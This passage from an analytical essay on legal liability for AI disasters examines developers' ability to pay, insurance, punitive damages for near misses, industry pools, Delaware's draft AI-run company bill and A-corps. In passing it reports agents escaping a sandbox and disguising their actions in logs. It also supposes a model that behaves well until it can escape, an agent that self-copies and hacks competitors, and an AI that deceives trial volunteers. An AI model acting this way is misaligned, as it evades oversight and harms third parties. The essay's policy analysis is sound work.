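| Developer | Could it pay $20 billion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Almost certainly | Net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions |
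| OpenAI | Uncertain | Valued at $300 billion but losing billions a year; investors might put in more money or withdraw |
| xAI | More likely than the other start-ups | Elon Musk's wealth; a large supercomputer |
| Anthropic | Probably not, unless it could raise more money | Valued at about $60 billion, with about $2 billion in annualised revenue |
| Mistral, Cohere, Scale AI, Imbue | Probably not | Much smaller revenues; assets that would be hard to sell |

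Many of a start-up's assets lose value in bankruptcy. Its researchers can leave, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

Trout thinks competition for customers does more than inability to pay to make AI developers neglect rare disasters. He had expected to find that inability to pay was the industry's main problem. But most of the leading companies could find $20 billion, and he doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if the law made them keep that much in cash. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

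His argument about the race is persuasive, but the $20 billion test is a poor guide to whether a company could pay for a real catastrophe. It measures whether the company could pay for a loss that insurers could also cover. Compensation for Fukushima has cost several times that amount, whichever exchange rate since 2011 is used.

The start-ups in the middle of the table are much larger than when Trout wrote. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and investors expected it to go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Both companies could now probably survive a $20 billion judgment.

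A company cannot spend its valuation, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. To turn it into cash, the company has to sell new shares, and after a disaster it would have to sell them at a much lower price, as Knight Capital did.

Suppose a disaster led investors to cut their valuation of a developer from $1.5 trillion to $150 billion, before counting any damages it owed. The developer could still raise $20 billion by selling about 13% of itself, but it could not raise $200 billion, because that is more than the whole company would be worth.

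Anthropic has already promised to spend far more than a year's revenue on computing power, so its revenue is not spare cash. If it went bankrupt and cancelled those contracts, its suppliers could claim damages, and most of their claims would rank equally with those of the people its models had harmed.

### What insurers cover

Most insurance for AI accidents comes from policies that do not mention AI, such as the professional liability cover that might pay claims against PocketOS. A general liability policy may also pay if AI in a physical product injures somebody. Insurers call this "silent AI". According to a report cited in Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, it accounts for more than 90% of their exposure to AI risks. Courts usually read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, which can help when a policy does not mention AI.

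Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In 2025 W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI. The industry is divided about how far to go. Anat Lior, a law professor who is a consultant to an insurer, told Douglas that she did not expect AI exclusions to spread as cyber exclusions had, because businesses use AI for almost everything.

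Businesses can also buy policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for mistakes by chatbots and other tools. These policies suit a company like Air Canada better than one whose agents attack outsiders.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Existing policies also cap the total payment for claims that arise from the same mistake. If a policy has a $5 million limit per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them.

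The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be only 1.5% of the sum in Trout's test.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If a small accident showed that a system could have caused an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

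In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate them, and punitive damages would be added to reflect the harm that a system willing to deceive people might have done with more power.

Weil's figures imply a simple formula. If *N* near misses happen for every catastrophe, the punitive damages for each near miss should be:

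(*H* − *A* − *I*) ÷ *N*

The developer in the earlier example could pay only $20 billion of the harm from a $100 billion disaster. With ten near misses for every disaster, each near miss would cost it $8 billion in punitive damages. If better containment halved the number of near misses as well as disasters, it would prevent an average of one near miss every ten years, saving the developer an average of $800 million a year. With the $200 million from before, the precaution would be worth $1 billion a year to the developer, the same as its value to society.

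The formula works only if the company can pay for each near miss. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. Trout puts that maximum at $20 billion, so the limit would be $20 trillion. If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would be $200 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal would fail if near misses were rare. They might well be rare for the most dangerous systems, since a model that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape.

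Nobody knows *N*, so a jury would have to choose a value, and each side could find a respectable expert to support its number. Suppose a developer had the same finances, and the jury had to estimate the chance that the attack on Hugging Face would have become a $100 billion disaster. Punitive damages would be $80 million if the jury chose one in 1,000 and $800 million if it chose one in 100.

American law is a further obstacle to Weil's proposal. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them even when the developer followed best practice. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in 2007 it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could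 have cost the victim millions. That precedent supports Weil's proposal, but most people whom a catastrophe might have harmed would be outside the case. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by replacing punitive damages with a civil penalty payable to the state.

### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself against damages it would never have to pay, so the law would have to require insurance. The company would then pay for the risk every year through its premium. The insurer could inspect the company's tests, charge less for better containment and refuse to cover a company that restarted tests after an escape.

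Trout favours a narrow insurance requirement that applies only to catastrophes and to a few large developers. He wants one specialised insurer to cover them all, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they put no outsider's money at risk. A single insurer could also pay for safety research that developers don't want to fund because their competitors would benefit too. American car insurers similarly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles.

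The main difficulty is setting premiums, because insurers normally base them on past losses and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. In other industries, insurers have charged too little to win customers, or rewarded paperwork instead of safety. A single mutual insurer would not have to compete on price, but it could still set the wrong premium, and it would be owned by the companies it was supposed to discipline.

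Legislatures also tend to require too little cover. In 1999 an accident at a Japanese nuclear fuel plant killed two workers and led to about 12.7 billion yen in compensation, of which the operator's compulsory insurance covered 1 billion. Japan later raised the requirements, but TEPCO's 120 billion yen of cover for Fukushima Daiichi was less than 1% of the compensation it now expects to pay.

Even a large insurance requirement would not solve the problem for the largest harms. If the developer in the example had to carry $20 billion of insurance instead of $5 billion, containment would be worth up to $350 million a year to it and its insurer, which is still less than the $500 million it costs.

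### An industry pool

The United States makes competing nuclear operators help pay for one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because insurers would not offer power companies enough cover to build reactors. Legal Planet's *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act* (2011) describes the scheme's two layers. Each operator buys ordinary insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to a limit, regardless of who was at fault. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do for victims.

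If AI developers shared liability through a pool, victims could receive more than any one developer could pay. Developers would also have a reason to watch each other, since each would lose money if another's carelessness caused harm. Japan in effect set up such a pool for TEPCO, but only after the Fukushima accident, too late to encourage anyone to prevent it.

Weil objects to the cap on liability. A cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it weakens the incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose six developers each promise up to $5 billion to a shared pool and, as under Price-Anderson, owe nothing more. Victims of the $100 billion disaster would receive $30 billion instead of $20 billion. But the developer responsible would lose $5 billion instead of its whole $15 billion, so containment would be worth only $50 million a year to it.

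Nuclear regulators can make up for a weak incentive by enforcing detailed safety rules, but Weil argues that nobody yet knows what rules would make advanced AI safe. A better AI pool would pay only after the responsible company had used up its own assets. It would still have far fewer members than the American nuclear industry, which has more than 90 reactors. An accident that damaged confidence in AI could also leave several members short of money at once.

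### Making shareholders pay more than they invested

The law could instead end shareholders' limited liability for injuries their company causes. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay the unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. Lenders can protect themselves by charging higher interest or demanding collateral, but accident victims never agreed to take a risk on the company.

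In the example, $80 billion of the harm is unpaid. An investor who owned 1% of the developer would owe $800 million, and one who owned $15,000 of its shares would owe $80,000. If courts could collect all of this, investors would demand precautions whose benefits to society justified their cost.

Collecting the money from shareholders would be extremely difficult. A public company has a great many shareholders in many countries, and the cost of pursuing a small shareholder could exceed what that shareholder owed. Shares would also tend to move to people whom courts could not reach or who had few other assets. A large investor could hold its stake through a subsidiary with no other assets, which would restore limited liability unless the law also made the investor liable for the subsidiary's debt.

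A fixed limit on shareholders' liability would be more practical. Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. A similar rule for an AI developer could apply only to investors who own more than, say, 5% of the company. It would be easiest to enforce at a private company like OpenAI, where a few large investors hold much of the stock.

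### Wind-down plans

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest American banks to file plans for their own failure, often called living wills. A bank has to explain how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without damaging the wider economy. If regulators reject a plan, they can require the bank to hold more capital or restrict its growth. In 2016 they found that the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, were not credible.

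No known law requires an AI developer to have such a plan. A useful plan would list every copy of the company's models, name the people who would guard them, and set aside money to pay those people for several months. It would also explain how hospitals and other important customers could move to another supplier. A plan that relied on the staff would need contracts to keep them, because a competitor could otherwise hire them first, as Google did at Character.AI.

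Such a plan does not increase the money available to victims, and its effect on precautions is indirect. If a government can let a developer fail without cutting off essential services, it has less reason to rescue the shareholders, so they have more reason to worry about accidents.

The experience of banks shows that a plan for a company's failure may not be used when it is needed. Credit Suisse and its regulators had spent years preparing for the bank's possible failure. When the bank got into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss government feared that following the plan would cause a wider crisis, so it used emergency powers to arrange a sale to UBS instead. A government would face a similar decision about an AI developer's plan if the company ran out of money while one of its models was still loose.

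## Companies run by AI and systems without an owner

Wind-down plans and insurance pools are designed for a developer that somebody is still running. But an AI system could outlast the company that built it, or hold money and do business with nobody supervising it. Officials in Delaware and several legal scholars have proposed new kinds of company for AI systems to run, so that people harmed by those systems can sue a defendant with assets. The same proposals could also shield the owner behind the company from liability.

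### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires staff. Legally, people or ordinary companies still manage such businesses. A draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would let an AI agent be the legal manager of a new type of business called an artificial intelligence company (AIC).

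The draft dates from 2 June 2026. At the end of October the state's AI Commission still had questions about it and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Legislators may take it up when they return in January 2027. Because the draft includes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to approve it.

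An AIC would have a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as manager. It would need no directors or employees. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and do any lawful business except banking. The agent would have to keep a signed record of everything it did. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

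At first, AICs could exist only as part of a 30-month trial. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the state's chief justice, would choose the participants. Applicants would have to be Delaware companies or other legal entities, so individuals could not take part directly.

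Applicants would also have to swear that they can shut the agent down. They would need a plan for ending the test early, including emergency measures to stop the agent from doing anything unauthorised.

The draft protects an AIC's business partners more than outsiders. An AIC could deal only with companies and other organisations, and would first have to tell them that the test is temporary, that the owner has a liability shield and that the state does not endorse the project. The committee would have to check that the applicant's plan protects these partners if the test fails. The applicant would also have to describe the risks outsiders face, but the committee would not have to check that the plan protects them. Hugging Face was an outsider in July and had no chance to read a warning or refuse a deal.

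### When the member has to pay

An AIC's debts would normally be its own. A court could not hold the member responsible merely because the AIC was its agent or instrument, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time. To meet that standard, an AIC would have to:

- be able to continue in business;
- have enough capital for the kind of business it does;
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due;
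- own assets worth more than all its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State;
- hold at least that minimum amount in cash or similar assets.

The draft gives no figure for the minimum and does not require insurance.

Even if the AIC had enough capital, the member would be liable if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of the law. The draft's broad definition of "willful" covers someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. But the member must have *used* the AIC for the violation, and an owner whose agent has escaped its control has hardly done that.

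Under another exception, which fits a loss of control better, the member is liable if it allowed the AIC to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. An owner that restarted an agent after several warnings, as OpenAI restarted its tests in July, would risk liability under this rule, though it could argue that hacking is not "business". The member also remains liable for its own conduct under ordinary law, so victims could still sue it for building the agent carelessly.

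The member's duty to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" may be victims' best protection, because creditors can enforce it. Suppose the minimum capital is $1 million, and an AIC with $3 million in assets and no debts causes $20 million of harm. It now needs more than $21 million in assets to be adequately capitalised, so its member owes it more than $18 million. Read literally, this duty would make the member pay for almost any harm the AIC did, which would eliminate limited liability.

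A judge might well reject that reading. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Under the draft, the shield also depends on how much capital the AIC had when it caused the harm, which would hardly matter if the member had to cover the loss afterwards. The legislature should settle the question, because the answer could determine whether victims in this example collect $3 million or $20 million.

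Even under the literal reading, a developer could limit what victims collect by creating a small company to serve as the AIC's member. If that company had $5 million, victims would collect at most $8 million. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to stay that way. The AIC must also reimburse its member for most of the costs of being sued as its owner, which would reduce the assets available to victims.

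Winning a case against an AIC might be easier than collecting the damages. The draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its agent knows or can work out, and that the agent intends its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. If courts applied these presumptions to claims under other laws, they would help claimants like LASST, which has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The draft does not make clear whether courts should do so, and Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the presumptions' practical effect uncertain. Delaware cannot, however, change the state of mind that a federal crime requires.

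### Closing an AIC

States rarely revoke the charter of a working business, but Delaware could close an AIC quickly. The Secretary of State could suspend a test and order the AIC's dissolution if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its member had broken the law or gone beyond what the committee approved. The member could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs.

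A creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital or acted unlawfully. An injured company with an unpaid claim could therefore bring the case itself, whereas only the attorney general can ask Delaware's courts to revoke an ordinary corporation's charter for misuse.

The draft also deals with a developer's failure. A member that goes bankrupt or dissolves stops being the member, and an AIC without a member must wind up. Bankruptcy judges may not always accept this rule, because federal law overrides some state rules that take property from a bankrupt company.

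Nobody would have to take charge of an AIC that had lost its member. The former member's legal representative "may" wind it up, and the court may appoint a receiver if there is good reason. Until one of them acted, the agent could keep running the company, which would exist only to pay its debts and close.

People who receive individual notice of the closure would have at least 120 days to submit a claim. Most others would have three years from a published notice. But the member must keep its records for only two years after leaving the trial, so the logs of the agent's actions could be gone before the time to sue runs out. The Act could also expire during those three years. Courts would probably preserve liabilities that had already arisen, but the draft has no rule on this.

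A liquidation might raise little money. If the AIC rented its model from a developer, a receiver could sell the AIC's equipment, contracts and customer accounts, and could pursue the member for missing capital. The developer would keep the model and could supply it to another AIC.

### A target for lawsuits or a shield

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan with John Nay, the head of the legal AI company Norm Ai. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". It also argues that a ban would fail, and that AI-run businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach if they have no legal home in the United States.

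Anonymous operators are unlikely to apply to a state committee, which weakens this argument. The companies that do apply will be registered Delaware businesses, which victims can already sue. For those businesses, the AIC creates a defendant with limited assets and may protect a wealthier one.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Patibanda-Sanchez says the state wants to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone. Zeberkiewicz's explanation of why companies would join and the judgment-proof problem both support Hoffman's concern. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the protection will "encourage riskier models to be used".

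Critics also argue that damages are only one restraint on a company. As Fasken explains, human managers can lose their jobs and reputations or go to prison, and they have a conscience and professional duties. An AI manager faces none of those penalties, and nobody can count on it to have a conscience.

After the attack on Hugging Face, reporters asked whether Delaware should slow down. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, replied that the agents had escaped from a technical sandbox, which is a sealed computing environment. Delaware's regulatory sandbox, he said, is a set of supervised legal rules, and he compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is correct, but the legal rules depend on the technical controls, because an order to stop a test works only if the member can still stop the agent.

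The same difficulty affects the agent's records. The June draft relies on the agent to document what it does, but some of the agents in the July attack disguised their actions in the logs. Fasken describes built-in limits and automatic checks before each action, and Delaware Public Media mentions lawyers reviewing the logs. The draft includes neither safeguard, though the committee could add them by rule.

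Delaware has a financial interest in the outcome. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House oversight committee, asked the state for its documents on the plan by 9 November. He was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors. The state is not known to have replied.

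### A-corps

Delaware's draft assumes that everyone knows which agent runs the company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard that can be to establish. In its hypothetical example, someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses several small open-source agents.

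Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist. The other systems report that they followed instructions, and nobody claims ownership of the system that approved the change.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a person who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects the system that did the harm. Counting models or copies does not identify these units, because copies of one model can have competing goals and different models can work together.

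Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. Each A-corp has a unique digital certificate that leads back to its owner. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other agents. A contract or payment counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate. Delaware's trial is voluntary, but Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would not be enough and also discuss legal mandates.

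They expect thick identity to develop from this arrangement. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and would hold both through A-corps. A manager that gave control to an agent with different goals could lose these resources, so it would choose and check its subordinates carefully. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money. The survivors would behave much like single agents and avoid causing harm, because damages would cost them resources.

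One reason to make the A-corp itself liable is that an agent may do harm without telling its owner, so suing the owner does not always change what the agent does. Owners could still be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise, victims would probably depend on the A-corp's own assets for compensation.

But an A-corp, like any other company, can lack the assets to pay a judgment, and its AI manager might spend everything the company has on its goal before a court could rule.

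The certificate is more useful for contracts than for break-ins, because a supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate, but an agent breaking into a computer has no reason to show one. Investigators would have to trace the computing power the agent used, which would be much easier if cloud companies served only agents that belonged to an A-corp.

### Identity without personhood

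A legislature could instead require AI agents to carry identifiers, without creating companies for them to run. Arbel and colleagues object that such approaches solve only the problem of thin identity, which is linking an AI's actions to a person or company. But a victim seeking compensation mainly needs to find a person or company with money. Number plates help victims find a car's owner without making the car a legal person, and they leave the owner's liability unchanged.

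American maritime law lets an injured person sue a ship itself. A marshal seizes the ship, and the court can sell it to pay the claim even if the owner never appears. A legislature could let courts treat an AI system's money, computing contracts and weights in the same way, but the system, unlike a ship, might copy itself before the seizure.

Tying liability to a thing can also protect its owner, as it does in shipping. An American law of 1851 lets a shipowner who was not personally at fault limit many claims to the ship's value after the accident. When the *Titanic* sank, its owner tried to limit its liability in the United States to about $92,000, the value of the recovered lifeboats plus the fares and freight charges. The owner eventually settled for $664,000.

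### A system that outlives its developer

Suppose a developer tests an agent that sells software services. The agent copies itself to rented servers outside the company, opens a cryptocurrency wallet and keeps selling its services. Over two years it earns $6 million, leaves $1 million in server bills unpaid and causes $10 million of harm by breaking into competitors' systems. The developer cannot find the agent and announces that it no longer claims ownership.

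Until that announcement, the developer probably still owned the agent, just as the victim of a theft still owns a stolen car. Software cannot own money, so somebody else must own the earnings. Under property law, the owner of a thing generally owns what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf, and a court could apply that rule to the $6 million. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors would probably get the money, because a bankrupt company's estate includes the profits from its property.

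It is less clear who owes the server bills. The contracts may not bind the developer, because it did not authorise the agent to rent anything. But if the developer or its liquidator claimed the earnings, a court would probably make the developer pay for the servers that produced them.

A developer that gave up ownership of an agent would still be liable for harm the agent had already caused, and probably for later harm too. A negligence claim depends on the carelessness that let the agent escape, and giving up ownership afterward does not undo that carelessness. Similarly, the keeper of a tiger is liable for what it does after it escapes. The Supreme Court held in *Midlantic* that even a bankruptcy trustee cannot abandon property in violation of certain safety laws.

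Renouncing the agent could hurt victims, because the first person to take possession of abandoned property traditionally becomes its owner. Somebody who captured the agent and its wallet might claim the whole $6 million. Maritime salvage law avoids this by giving the rescuer a reward and leaving the ship with its owner. With a 20% reward, the finder would receive $1.2 million, leaving $4.8 million for the server companies and the victims, or about 44% of what they are owed.

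If the developer no longer existed, a Delaware court might still appoint a receiver for the wallet, because a dissolved company's property can remain available to its claimants. In England the property would pass to the Crown, which can refuse it.

Seizing the money would be harder than deciding who owns it. A judge cannot make software hand over the key to a wallet. If the agent held a major stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar, the issuer could usually freeze it. Nobody can freeze bitcoin, so the authorities would have to find the key or wait for the agent to move the money through an exchange. Cutting off the agent's rented servers would stop the copies running on them, but not a copy running on stolen machines.

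### What victims could collect

The table uses the earlier example of $20 million in harm. It covers a case in which the agent comes from a developer with $500 million, the business running the agent is liable, and neither the developer nor any other owner is separately at fault. It excludes legal costs.

| Arrangement | Victims could collect | What a court could liquidate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the agent itself | $20 million | The developer's assets, including the model, if it did not pay |
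| Ordinary subsidiary with $100,000 | $100,000 | The subsidiary's few assets |
| AIC with $3 million, if the member need not cover the harm | $3 million | Cash, equipment and contracts, but not a rented model |
| The same AIC, if a member with $5 million must cover the harm | $8 million | The AIC's assets and its claim against the member |
| A-corp with $3 million | $3 million | Its money, property and computing power |
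| Developer runs an agent with a compulsory identifier | $20 million | The same as without the identifier, but victims can find the developer more easily |
| Agent whose owner nobody can find | Whatever a court can seize | The wallet, server contracts and any copies of the weights |

Victims would get more from an AIC than from a nearly empty subsidiary, which developers can already create, but less than from a rich developer that runs its agents itself, as OpenAI did in July. In that case, an AIC would mainly limit the developer's liability.

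Fasken raises the possibility of compulsory insurance or a parent company guarantee. If the developer gave a full guarantee, victims in the example would collect the whole $20 million and could still use the draft's presumptions about knowledge and intent. But the developer would lose the liability shield, which Zeberkiewicz describes as the reason to join the trial.
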